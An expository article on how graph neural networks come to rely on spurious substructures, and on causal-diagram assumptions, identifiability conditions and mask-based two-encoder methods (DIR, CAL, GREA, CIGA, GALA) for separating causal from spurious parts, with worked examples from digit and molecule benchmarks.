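# Separating causal from spurious substructures in graph neural networks

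## Why graph neural networks rely on substructures that do not cause the label

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. Chemists use GNNs to predict how molecules behave, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and GNNs are also used for social networks, road traffic and images cut into regions. Often only a small part of the graph determines the label. In an example from *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), whether a molecule causes mutations depends on functional groups such as NO2, not on its carbon rings. But if most of the mutagenic molecules in a training set also happen to contain a certain ring, a GNN can learn to rely on the ring, score well, and then fail on molecules that have the ring but are not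 mutagenic, or are mutagenic but lack the ring.

A family of methods tries to prevent this reliance by dividing each graph, or the network's internal representation of it, into a part that determines the label and a part that only correlates with it. Most use two encoders (networks or branches that turn each part into a vector) and add training objectives that keep the vectors separate. The problem they address comes from how an ordinary GNN predicts a label.

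### From nodes to a label

A GNN starts with a list of numbers for every node, its feature vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, write one layer as two operations on a node $u$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}_u$:

$$a_u^{(l+1)} = \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_v^{(l)} : v \in \mathcal{N}_u\}), \qquad h_u^{(l+1)} = \text{COMBINE}(h_u^{(l)}, a_u^{(l+1)})$$

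Here $h_u^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $u$ after layer $l$, and $h_u^{(0)}$ holds its original features. In each layer, the node collects its neighbours' vectors and then merges the result with its own vector, a process called message passing.

Ethanol, for example, is a chain of carbon, carbon and oxygen when its hydrogens are left out. Let carbon have the features (1, 0) and oxygen (0, 1), and let both operations be addition. After one layer, the end carbon has the vector (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0). The middle carbon has two neighbours, so its vector is (1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), and the oxygen's is (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). Classifying the whole molecule requires a single vector, so a readout step (also called pooling) combines the node vectors. Adding them gives (5, 2). Dimethyl ether has the same atoms in the order carbon, oxygen, carbon, and the same procedure gives (4, 3). Both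 molecules summed to (2, 1) before the layer, so one round of message passing is enough to distinguish them.

In a working GNN, learned weights replace the plain addition, and each additional layer brings in information from nodes one step further away. The common designs differ mainly in how they aggregate. A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses a fixed convolution, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each feature, as *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* describes. In graph classification, a final classifier then maps the graph vector to a label. Because the readout includes every node and nothing in the design marks which atoms matter, training can draw on any region of the graph that helps predict the label.

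### Causal and spurious parts

Let $G$ be a graph with label $Y$. The causal subgraph $G_c$ is the part of $G$ that researchers assume determines $Y$. The spurious subgraph $G_s$ is the rest, which may correlate with $Y$ without determining it. Terminology varies. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) uses the terms "stable" and "environmental" features, and lists "rationale" as another name for the causal part.

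An environment $E$ is a group of data collected under the same conditions, such as molecules measured in one assay (a laboratory test procedure) or built on one scaffold (a shared core structure). A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions, and test data from outside the training distribution are called out-of-distribution. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists shifts in node attributes, graph structure and graph size, which can occur together. The paper's formal goal is a network that minimises the loss in the worst environment, $\max_e R^e$, where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$.

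Ordinary training pursues a different target. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all $n$ training graphs and minimises their average loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(G_i), Y_i)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$ and $\ell$ the loss on one graph. A cue that lowers this average is useful whether or not it will hold elsewhere.

To state how much a cue tells about the label, the literature uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

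$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is measured in bits and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. If two classes are equally common, a feature that always reveals the label carries one bit about it, and a feature that matches the label with probability $p$ in each class carries $1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

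Fan and colleagues built a dataset in which they could control the spurious part. They took images of handwritten digits and assigned each of the ten digits a background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. The bias degree is the share of images that receive their digit's colour. At a bias degree of 0.9, 90% of the zeros have a red background and the remaining 10% have a random one. They then cut each image into at most 75 superpixels, small patches that become the nodes of a graph. Each node has three features for the patch's average colour and two for its position, and edges join nearby patches. The training set has 10,000 such graphs. In every graph, the digit's strokes form the causal subgraph, which determines the label, and the background forms the spurious subgraph.

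The decisive test used 10,000 graphs with the same colours, but the colours were no longer related to the digits. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three ordinary GNNs on these unbiased graphs.

| Network | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.9 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.43 | 28.97 | 13.50 |
| GIN | 57.75 | 36.78 | 16.04 |
| GCNII | 69.70 | 57.68 | 41.00 |

At the highest bias, the GCN scores barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. On test graphs with the same bias as the training set, accuracy was close to the bias degree, which is about what a network would score using the background alone. Background colours absent from training lowered the GCN's scores further, to 36.88%, 23.07% and 11.88%. Accuracy also depends on the architecture. At a bias of 0.95, GCNII, a variant designed for greater depth, is three times as accurate as the GCN.

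The result is odder than it may look. A network that read the digit could be right on every training graph, while a network that reads the colour must get some of them wrong, so the colour is not the best rule available even on the training data. Fan and colleagues explain the preference by simplicity. A uniform background is easier to learn than the shape of a digit, and it brings the loss down fast. At bias 0.95 only about 500 of the 10,000 training graphs have a randomly chosen background, which leaves little pressure to learn anything else. (The same paper introduces DisC, one of the two-encoder methods.)

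Later experiments also suggest that graph neural networks rely on spurious cues, with some complications. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) coloured only two corner patches of each digit graph according to the label, and randomised those colours at test. GraphSAGE, another common design, scored 31.5%, a GCN 26.28%, a GAT 22.61% and a GIN 0.20%. Reliance on colour alone does not explain the GIN's score, because random colours should still match the right digit about one time in ten. Younesian and colleagues also trained without early stopping so that the shortcut would take full effect. In a second dataset, they attached one of two motifs to random graphs of 50 nodes and, in the training set only, added one node whose colour gave the label away. Without that node, the four networks scored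 between 50.93% and 60.40%, where guessing gives 50%. The cue was unusually strong, since the giveaway colours had a feature value of 100 and ordinary colours had a value of 1.

### Molecules

Painted backgrounds are artificial, and chemical data hide their coincidences better. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, made up 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to a protein, such as "a primary amine and an ether and a phenyl", and labelled real molecules by these rules. Because they had written the rules, they knew which atoms were causal. They balanced each dataset so that every combination of present and absent fragments was equally common, and trained two kinds of graph network. On held-out molecules the networks were nearly perfect, with an AUC close to 1.0. (AUC is the probability that a randomly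 chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; chance gives 0.5.)

McCloskey and colleagues then used an attribution method, which gives every atom a share of the prediction, and computed the same measure over atoms to test whether those named in the rule ranked above the others. For the amine, ether and phenyl rule, one network scored 0.995 over molecules but only 0.7 over atoms. They used the misplaced attributions to choose edits to one molecule, changing a few ring atoms and inserting a carbon. The edited molecule still obeyed the rule, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. Without such edits, a low score over atoms could mean that the attribution method was at fault.

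A further test used a plausible rule for binding to the protein ADRB2: a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to an ionised amine. The network scored 1.0 on held-out molecules, but its attributions scored 0.11 on atoms. They consistently picked out only the ionised amine, which is part of the causal fragment. So a network can also go wrong by learning only part of the causal subgraph, if that part is enough to predict the label in the available data. Testing on held-out molecules from the same collection does not expose either fault, because they share the training set's coincidences.

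Real affinity measurements give weaker evidence on this point. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found that 49% of the complexes in a standard test set had close matches in the usual training database. A lookup that ignored the protein and averaged the affinities of the five training complexes with the most similar small molecules reached a correlation of 0.707 with the measured values. After they removed similar and redundant training complexes, the lookup's correlation fell to 0.625, and the performance of Pafnucy, a well-known neural network for the task, dropped close to the level of such lookups. GenScore, a graph-based model, lost much less. Near-duplicates are a different problem from a correlation that changes between environments, but the lookup shows how well a method can score on a benchmark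 using only the small molecule.

### A case small enough to calculate

Much of the research uses synthetic graphs that consist of a causal subgraph, called the motif, and a spurious one, called the base. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set in which 90% of the graphs with a house-shaped motif have a tree as their base. A GNN can then identify most of the house graphs by detecting the tree. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) describes each environment with two probabilities: the probability $\alpha$ that the motif disagrees with the label, which is the same in every environment, and the probability $\beta_e$ that the base disagrees with the label, which varies between environments.

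In one example, each graph contains a motif and a base and has one of two equally common labels. A house motif and a tree base match the first label, while a cycle motif and a ladder base match the second. The motif matches the label in 85% of graphs in every environment. The base matches it in 95% of graphs in environment A and 80% in environment B. The motif and base are independent given the label. The training set contains equal numbers of graphs from A and B, so the base matches the label in 87.5% of training graphs, but it matches in only 10% of test graphs.

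| Which part matches the label | Pooled training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Motif and base | 74.4% | 8.5% |
| Motif only | 10.6% | 76.5% |
| Base only | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| Neither | 1.9% | 13.5% |

When the base and the motif indicate the same label, any sensible rule predicts that label, so the rules differ only on graphs where the two disagree. In the training data, the base is right and the motif wrong in 13.1% of all graphs, while the reverse is true in 10.6%. The best possible classifier for the pooled data therefore follows the base when they disagree. In terms of log-odds, the base contributes $\ln(0.875/0.125) \approx 1.95$ and the motif $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, so the base always outweighs the motif. This classifier scores 87.5% in training but 10% at test, far below chance. A classifier that used only the motif would score 85% on both.

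In the digits example, a network settled for an easy rule although a perfect one existed. Here the network fits the ordinary training objective correctly, so neither more data from the same environments nor a better optimiser would help. Mutual information alone does not show which substructure is causal either. In the pooled data, the base carries 0.46 bits about the label and the motif 0.39. At test the base carries 0.53 bits, but its relation to the label has reversed. Comparing the environments reveals that the base is spurious, because its reliability drops from 95% to 80% while the motif's stays the same, and in B alone the motif is already the better predictor. Pooling hides this difference, and environment labels for the graphs are often missing because assigning them takes expert knowledge.

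Results from trained networks match the arithmetic fairly closely. Chen and colleagues generated graphs with three motifs and three labels, and tested on graphs whose base carried no information about the label. With a motif strength of 0.8 and a base strength of 0.7 in training, an ordinary GIN scored 75.65%. When they raised only the base strength, to 0.9, accuracy fell to 51.37%. A network that used only the base would have scored about 33%, so the GIN still made some use of the motif. They also ran a two-class version of the coloured digits in which the digit matches the label in 75% of graphs, while the colour matches it in 85% of training graphs and 10% of test graphs. Ordinary training reached 21.56% test accuracy, compared with 67.76% for their upper-bound reference.

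A practitioner who wants a network to base its predictions on the motif has to start with assumptions, especially about what the spurious part depends on, because these determine whether the two parts can be distinguished from the data at all. The architecture then needs two branches and a mechanism that assigns edges or features to one or the other. The branches do not specialise by themselves, so the practitioner must choose objectives that draw the stable information into the causal branch and keep the rest out. The finished model must then be compared with an ordinarily trained one, using test data whose distribution has actually shifted. Good accuracy can come from an incomplete or wrong subgraph, as in the molecule example, so a separate test is needed to check whether the features in the causal branch are causal.

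## Choosing a causal diagram and knowing when the two parts can be told apart

Researchers usually use a structural causal model to state what the spurious part depends on. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model as a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, where each arrow stands for direct causation. Each variable is a function of the variables that point to it, plus its own noise term. For example, the equation $S := f(Y, E)$ means that changing $Y$ by hand would change $S$, but not the reverse. The arrows also imply that certain variables are independent, and the training objectives for the two branches rely on these independences.

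### Reading independence from a diagram

Two variables can depend on each other only if an open path connects them. A path may run along arrows in either direction, and the variables on it decide whether it is open:

- A chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) is open. Holding B fixed closes it.
- A collider (A → B ← C) is closed. Holding B fixed, or holding fixed anything that B causes, opens it.

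Colliders are the less intuitive case. Suppose a motif has 5 or 6 nodes and a base has 10 or 11, chosen independently. The size of the motif then gives no information about the size of the base. But among graphs with 16 nodes in total, a 5-node motif always comes with an 11-node base. The whole graph $G$ is a collider because both of its parts point to it in the causal diagram.

Forks produce confounding, in which one variable influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) observe in *Domain Generalization*, a survey of causal methods for new domains, that most of these methods try to correct for confounding.

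### The three diagrams

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare three diagrams. In all of them the causal subgraph determines the label, $Y := f_{\text{inv}}(G_c)$, and the environment points only to the spurious subgraph. They differ in what else points to the spurious subgraph (noise terms omitted):

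$$\text{Covariate: } G_s := f(E) \qquad \text{FIIF: } G_s := f(G_c, E) \qquad \text{PIIF: } G_s := f(Y, E)$$

In the 2022 paper that introduced CIGA, a contrastive training method, Chen and colleagues draw the FIIF and PIIF arrows between two hidden variables, $C$ and $S$, which then generate $G_c$ and $G_s$. They also allow mixtures, in which one piece of the spurious part follows $C$ and another follows $Y$. (Treating a whole subgraph as one causal variable is itself open to objection.)

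The covariate diagram fits cases where laboratories attach a functional group to whatever scaffolds they have in stock. In the GOOD-Motif benchmark, each graph contains one of three motifs, which determines its label, and the environment determines the shape of the base, so the test graphs can have bases that never occurred in training.

FIIF stands for "fully informative invariant features". Here the base follows the motif, as the tree follows the house in the training set of Wu and colleagues. A chemical case would be a functional group that chemists can easily attach to only one type of ring. The causal subgraph is then a confounder, since it influences both $G_s$ and $Y$. Averaging over it gives the effect of changing the base by hand:

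$$\sum_{g_c} P(Y \mid g_s, g_c)\,P(g_c) = \sum_{g_c} P(Y \mid g_c)\,P(g_c) = P(Y)$$

The base drops out, so replacing it would not change the label.

In the PIIF ("partially informative invariant features") case, the base depends on the label. To build one such dataset, Chen and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random and then made the node features depend on the flipped labels. In chemistry, a curator might fill the "active" class from one series of compounds and the "inactive" class from another, so that the scaffold depends on the measured label, including any measurement errors.

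PIIF differs from FIIF only if the label is noisy. If $G_c$ determined $Y$ without error, a base that depended on $Y$ would in effect depend on $G_c$. With noise, the base contains information about labelling errors that the motif lacks, so it helps predict the label even when the motif is known. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) formalizes this using unique information, which is information about the label that one part has and the other lacks. The spurious part has no unique information under FIIF, but under PIIF it may be more informative than the causal part, equally informative or less informative. In the paper's example, $Y = C + N_c$ and $S = Y + N_s$, so $S$ predicts $Y$ better than $C$ does whenever the noise $N_c$ is much larger than $N_s$.

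The two earlier examples differ in this way. In the digit graphs of Fan and colleagues, the colour follows the digit, so the diagram is FIIF and the colour can never be a better predictor than the digit. The two-class example with a motif and a base is PIIF, so the base can be a better predictor than the motif.

The causal diagram does not determine how badly ordinary training fails. Gui and colleagues built three versions of a three-class motif dataset, with an unfamiliar type of base at test time. With probability 0.9, the size of the base was determined by the motif in the FIIF version and by the label in the PIIF version. Ordinary training scored 37.22% on FIIF, 62.45% on PIIF and 57.56% on the third version, which used covariate shift.

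### Which independences hold

The table lists four independences that a training objective might impose. The entries apply to the true subgraphs and may not hold for a network's estimates of them.

| Diagram | $G_c$ independent of $E$ | $G_s$ independent of $Y$ | $G_c$ independent of $G_s$ | $G_c$ independent of $G_s$ given $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FIIF | Yes | No | No | No |
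| PIIF | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The causal part $G_c$ is independent of the environment $E$ in all three diagrams because a collider blocks every path between them. The environment's only arrow goes to $G_s$, so every path starts with $E \to G_s$. All three diagrams contain $E \to G_s \to G \leftarrow G_c$, which is blocked at $G$. FIIF adds $E \to G_s \leftarrow G_c$ and PIIF adds $E \to G_s \leftarrow Y \leftarrow G_c$, both blocked at $G_s$. Gui and colleagues give the same argument.

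In the covariate diagram, the only path between the spurious part $G_s$ and the label $Y$ is $G_s \to G \leftarrow G_c \to Y$, which the collider $G$ blocks. The FIIF diagram connects them through the open fork $G_s \leftarrow G_c \to Y$, and the PIIF diagram has a direct arrow from $Y$ to $G_s$.

In the covariate diagram, the only path between the causal and spurious parts is again the one through $G$. FIIF has a direct arrow between the parts, and PIIF connects them through the chain $G_c \to Y \to G_s$.

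Holding the label $Y$ fixed closes the PIIF chain, which makes the two parts independent. In the pooled motif-and-base data, for instance, the two parts indicate the same class in 76.3% of graphs, compared with 50% if they were independent. Within each label, both parts match the label in 0.85 × 0.875 = 74.4% of graphs, the product of their separate rates. Holding $Y$ fixed does not affect the direct arrow in FIIF, and it opens no path in the covariate diagram because $Y$ is not a collider there.

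A penalty on any dependence between the two branches therefore suits only the covariate diagram. Under PIIF, it discourages the correct split unless dependence is measured only among graphs with the same label. Only the independence of $G_c$ from $E$ holds in every diagram, and enforcing it requires environment labels.

The entries have exceptions. "No" means that the arrows allow dependence, though particular functions can cancel it. In a noise-free benchmark with one motif per class, fixing the label also fixes the motif, so the last FIIF entry becomes "yes". Selection can also turn a "yes" into a "no". For example, a database that admits only molecules below a certain size conditions on an effect of $G$, which makes the two parts dependent in every diagram.

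Independence of $G_c$ from the environment $E$ is also a stronger condition than an invariant relation between $G_c$ and the label. If 70% of the graphs in one assay and 30% in another contain the house motif, then $G_c$ depends on $E$, even if the motif predicts the label equally well in both. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) requires $P(Y \mid G_c)$ to stay the same across environments but does not require independence, which it describes as an even stronger assumption. It also requires the causal subgraphs in the test data to lie within the range of those in training, because no classifier can be expected to handle entirely new ones without further assumptions.

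### Two explanations for the same pooled data

Knowing the diagram does not tell a practitioner which part of the graph is $G_c$. In the 2023 paper that introduced the GALA method, Chen and colleagues study this problem with two-piece graphs. For each graph they draw a label $Y$ of −1 or +1 with equal probability, and then generate the parts from

$$G_c := f^{G_c}\big(Y \cdot \text{Rad}(\alpha)\big), \qquad G_s := f^{G_s}\big(Y \cdot \text{Rad}(\beta_e)\big)$$

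where $\text{Rad}(\alpha)$ is −1 with probability $\alpha$ and +1 otherwise. Finally they join the parts at random. An environment is a pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$, so in the motif-and-base example A is (0.15, 0.05), B is (0.15, 0.20) and the equal mixture of the two is (0.15, 0.125). (The label comes first here, but with symmetric flips the joint distribution is the same as if the motif had come first.)

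The following table adds a second process in which the base is causal and the motif is spurious. It gives the percentage of graphs in which each part matches the label.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the motif is causal: motif | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| If the motif is causal: base | 95 | 80 | 87.5 |
| If the base is causal: motif | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| If the base is causal: base | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

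With environment labels, the two cases are easy to distinguish because only the spurious part's reliability changes between environments. A hundred graphs from each environment would usually be enough to tell 95% reliability from 80%, provided someone has already located the motif and the base.

The pooled data are identical whether the motif or the base is causal. Both cases give the four percentages worked out earlier for graphs where both parts match the label, only the motif does, only the base does, or neither does. An algorithm that receives only these graphs and their labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More data would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise.

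Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for data pooled from several environments, another process can generate the same joint distribution with different invariant features. They tested this with two sets of coloured digit images. In the first, the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images in every environment, while the colour matches in 80% or 90%, depending on the environment. In the second, the colour matches in 85% of images in every environment, while the shape matches in 80% or 70%. When the environments are pooled, both sets have a 75% match for shape and 85% for colour. At test, the cue that had varied between environments matched the label in only 10% of images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

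| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

LfF gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, and EIIL uses a biased model to infer environments. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. EIIL succeeds on the first dataset because it assumes that the easy, strongly predictive cue is spurious. When this is false, it discards the causal feature.

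### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

In the GALA paper, Chen and colleagues propose two conditions. Variation sufficiency requires that for every spurious subgraph there are two training environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ with

$$P^{e_1}(Y \mid G_s) \neq P^{e_2}(Y \mid G_s), \qquad P^{e_1}(Y \mid G_c) = P^{e_2}(Y \mid G_c)$$

Without this condition, even environment labels do not help. Suppose the base matched the label in 87.5% of graphs in both A and B. It would then pass every invariance test that the motif passes. The same training environments could also arise from a second problem in which the base is the causal part, and an algorithm that recovered the motif in the first problem would wrongly return it in the second.

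Variation consistency is a condition for data without environment labels. It requires $H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$ in every training environment, where the conditional entropy $H(C \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $C$, in bits, that remains once $Y$ is known. A part that always matches the label has a conditional entropy of zero. Chen and colleagues explain the condition as a consistent ordering, in which the same part has the stronger correlation with the label in every environment. In their example of a violation, the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) pool to (0.2, 0.2). The two parts are then equally reliable, and exchanging their roles leaves the data unchanged.

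They conclude that if either condition fails, no learning algorithm can capture the invariance of two-piece graphs. The proof for variation consistency starts from pooled data $(\alpha, \beta)$ and an algorithm that correctly picks $G_c$. It then constructs environments $(\alpha_1, \beta)$ and $(\alpha_2, \beta)$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ average to $\alpha$. Pooling these environments gives the same data as before, so the algorithm still picks $G_c$, even though the other part is now the invariant one.

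That argument never uses the equality of the two strengths, so it also applies when they differ. In Lin and colleagues' two datasets of digits, the spurious cue varies, the strengths differ in every environment, and their order never changes within a dataset. Both conditions therefore hold in both datasets, yet the pooled distributions are identical. Variation consistency does not resolve this counterexample, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. The conditions rule out some cases where $G_c$ cannot be identified, but they are not enough to identify it from pooled data.

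GALA contrasts graphs that a biased model classifies correctly with graphs it gets wrong. The third assumption of its theorem is that the spurious parts in these two groups share no information once the label is known. When the groups come from pooled data alone, this assumption cannot follow from the other two. If it did, the method would have to recover different parts from identical data. The guarantee therefore depends on a property of the split that pooled data cannot confirm.

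The motif-and-base example also shows a mismatch between the formula and its explanation. The motif's conditional entropy is 0.61 bits in both environments, while the base's is 0.29 bits in A and 0.72 bits in B. The two values differ in each environment, as the formula requires, but the motif's is higher in A and lower in B.

### Assuming that the causal part is more tightly tied to the label

CIGA, which favours subgraphs that graphs with the same label have in common, avoids the ambiguity with a stronger assumption:

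$$H(C \mid Y) \leq H(S \mid Y)$$

Chen and colleagues call this "better clustered invariant features". They reason that the label depends on $C$ alone, so graphs with the same label should resemble each other more in $C$ than in $S$.

The pooled example breaks the assumption. For a part that disagrees with the label with probability $p$, the conditional entropy is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This gives

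$$H(C \mid Y) = 0.61 \text{ bits } (p = 0.15), \qquad H(S \mid Y) = 0.54 \text{ bits } (p = 0.125)$$

The base is more strongly associated with the label, so a method that relies on the assumption would identify it as the causal part. The assumption would hold in B alone.

For two-valued cues like these, the assumption means treating the stronger cue as causal. DisC, the two-encoder method of Fan and colleagues, instead treats the strong, easily learned cue as spurious. Each assumption is correct for only one of Lin and colleagues' two datasets. Chen and colleagues point out that, in practice, it is usually unknown which correlation is stronger.

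Their experiments show that accuracy depends heavily on whether the motif or the base is stronger. On their three-class graphs with a motif strength of 0.8, CIGA reached 83.21% when the base strength was 0.7 but only 57.87% when it was 0.9, in each case 6 to 8 points above ordinary training. When the motif strength was also lowered to 0.7, CIGA scored 43.62% and ordinary training 42.73%. Satisfying a method's assumption about which part is stronger does not guarantee high accuracy. DisC assumes that the base is stronger, as it was in the last two settings, but scored only 45.06% and 39.42% there.

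The inequality is also an imperfect measure of which part predicts the label better. Suppose every base in the example also had one of 16 equally common side chains unrelated to the label. $H(S \mid Y)$ would rise by 4 bits to 4.54 and the assumption would hold easily, but the base would still carry more information about the label than the motif. CIGA's second version uses the assumption to justify constraining the spurious part to be no more informative about the label than the causal part. That constraint does not follow from the assumption when the spurious part varies more overall. Halder and colleagues object to the constraint under PIIF, where it can put parts of the true spurious subgraph into the selected causal one.

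### What environment labels cost and what can replace them

The CIGA paper treats environment labels for graphs as hard to obtain. Gui and colleagues disagree, because many of the labels in existing benchmarks come from simple groupings or deterministic algorithms. For example, a program can easily sort molecules by scaffold or size. Gui and colleagues concede that such labels may be inaccurate, but report that they help in practice.

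Whether an easily obtained side variable $Z$, such as time or location, is suitable for inferring environments depends on the causal diagram. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for their method, which infers environments from $Z$. First, $Z$ must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, so that $H(Y \mid G_c, Z) = H(Y \mid G_c)$ in the notation used here. A variable that is an effect of the label violates this condition. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some grouping by $Z$ across which the feature's relation to the label changes. They prove that these conditions are sufficient and, under further assumptions, necessary for the method to select the right features.

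Under PIIF the spurious part is an effect of the label, so environment labels computed from it can mislead. If a practitioner sorted the pooled motif-and-base graphs by type of base and treated the two groups as environments, 98% of the house-motif graphs with a tree base would have the first label, but only 45% of those with a ladder base would. The causal motif would therefore look unstable, while the base would show no instability because it does not vary within a group. Under the covariate and FIIF diagrams, the same grouping would not change the relation between motif and label.

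Lin and colleagues' experiments, on data other than graphs, fit both conditions. In one task, detecting smiles in photographs, smiling was spuriously linked to gender. With one annotated attribute as $Z$, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.62%, about the same as ordinary training. With seven attributes it rose to 67.27%, while IRM with the true environments reached 75.03%. In classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better as $Z$ than climate did (66.06% against 62.50% in the new region). They attribute this difference to climate carrying information about land cover itself.

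Other methods are designed to create the missing environments. One approach combines the estimated causal part of one graph with the estimated spurious part of another and keeps the first graph's label. If the two estimates are swapped, recombination makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues prove that the true causal part then matches the label in only half of the new graphs, while the spurious part remains as strongly correlated with the label as before. In the motif-and-base example, (0.15, 0.125) would become (0.5, 0.125), and the motif would carry no information about the label. GREA, a method of this kind, beat ordinary training by 5 to 7 points when the motif was the stronger cue, but lost to it by 1 to 4 points when the base was stronger.

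Methods that infer environment labels had mixed results on the same graphs. MoleOOD scored below ordinary training in all four settings. GIL scored 6 to 7 points above ordinary training in the two settings where the motif was stronger. In the remaining two, it matched ordinary training in one and scored nearly 3 points below it in the other.

Another option is to assume more about the label. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), which addresses hidden environments, assumes that $Y = f^*(G_c) + \epsilon$, with noise $\epsilon$ independent of the whole graph. This excludes PIIF, since a spurious part that depends on the label also depends on its noise. In the motif-and-base example, the base disagrees with the motif in 87.5% of the graphs where the label differs from the one the motif indicates, but in only 12.5% of the rest.

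## Building and training separate encoders for the two parts

Most methods, whatever causal diagram they assume, divide the graph with a mask $m$, a set of weights between 0 and 1. The causal branch receives the graph weighted by $m$, and the spurious branch receives it weighted by $1 - m$. The two parts are not labeled in advance, so the model has to learn the mask from the training losses alone.

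### What the mask divides

DIR ("discovering invariant rationales"), the method of Wu and colleagues, masks edges. A GNN computes a vector $Z_i$ for every node, and the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets the weight

$$M_{ij} = \sigma(Z_i^\top Z_j)$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DIR builds the causal subgraph from the highest-weighted edges and the nodes they touch. An edge mask suits tasks in which the wiring determines the label, and a chemist can inspect the selected bonds.

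If a method masks only edges, the causal branch still receives all the node features, including spurious ones such as a background colour. In *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduce CAL, which masks both nodes and edges. A GNN encodes the graph, and two small networks then give each node and each edge a causal and a spurious weight that sum to one. When Sui and colleagues fixed all node weights at 0.5, accuracy fell much further than when they fixed the edge weights.

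GREA masks only nodes, and it does so after encoding. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, use one GNN to compute a weight $m_v$ for each node and another to compute node vectors $H_v$ from the whole graph. The two parts are then weighted sums:

$$z_c = \sum_v m_v H_v, \qquad z_s = \sum_v (1 - m_v) H_v$$

This design avoids having to cut up graphs, encode the pieces again, and decide how to join fragments of two different molecules. The drawback is leakage, because message passing mixes the two parts before the mask is applied. In the ethanol example, the middle carbon has the vector (2, 1) after one layer, and the 1 comes from the neighbouring oxygen. A mask that keeps only this carbon therefore also keeps the information that an oxygen is attached. Liu and colleagues regard such context as an advantage, which it is when the neighbours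 are causal.

iMoLD also encodes first and separates afterwards. *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023) describes a GNN followed by residual vector quantisation, a module that maps continuous vectors to a learnable codebook of discrete ones, which all molecules share. A second GNN computes scores that split the result into an invariant and a spurious vector. The codebook limits how many distinct patterns the representation can express, which may make it harder to store incidental detail. The training objective is self-supervised and does not depend on the type of task.

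### Soft weights, ranked edges or sampled edges

CAL and GREA use soft weights, which are easy to train because a small change in a weight produces a small change in the loss. But soft weights rarely reach zero, and an edge with a weight of 0.1 still transmits a signal that later layers can learn to amplify. If the weights stay near 0.5, both branches receive almost the same graph.

DIR ranks the edges and keeps a fixed share $r$ of them, for example 40%, as the causal subgraph. The branches then have no edge in common, but the same share has to suit every graph. A house motif has six edges. In a graph with 20 edges, $r = 0.3$ keeps exactly six, so a perfect ranking recovers the house. In a graph with 60 edges it keeps 18, and at least 12 of them belong to the base. Wu and colleagues deliberately included graphs with larger bases in their test data, and a fixed share does worst on these.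 Ranking also has no useful gradient, since a small change in a score usually leaves the same edges selected. An implementation must therefore pass the gradient to the scores another way, such as by using them as weights on the selected edges.

GREA uses a looser constraint, penalising the distance between the average node weight and a target $\gamma$, so individual graphs can deviate from the target. On two polymer datasets, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy varied little over a wide range of targets.

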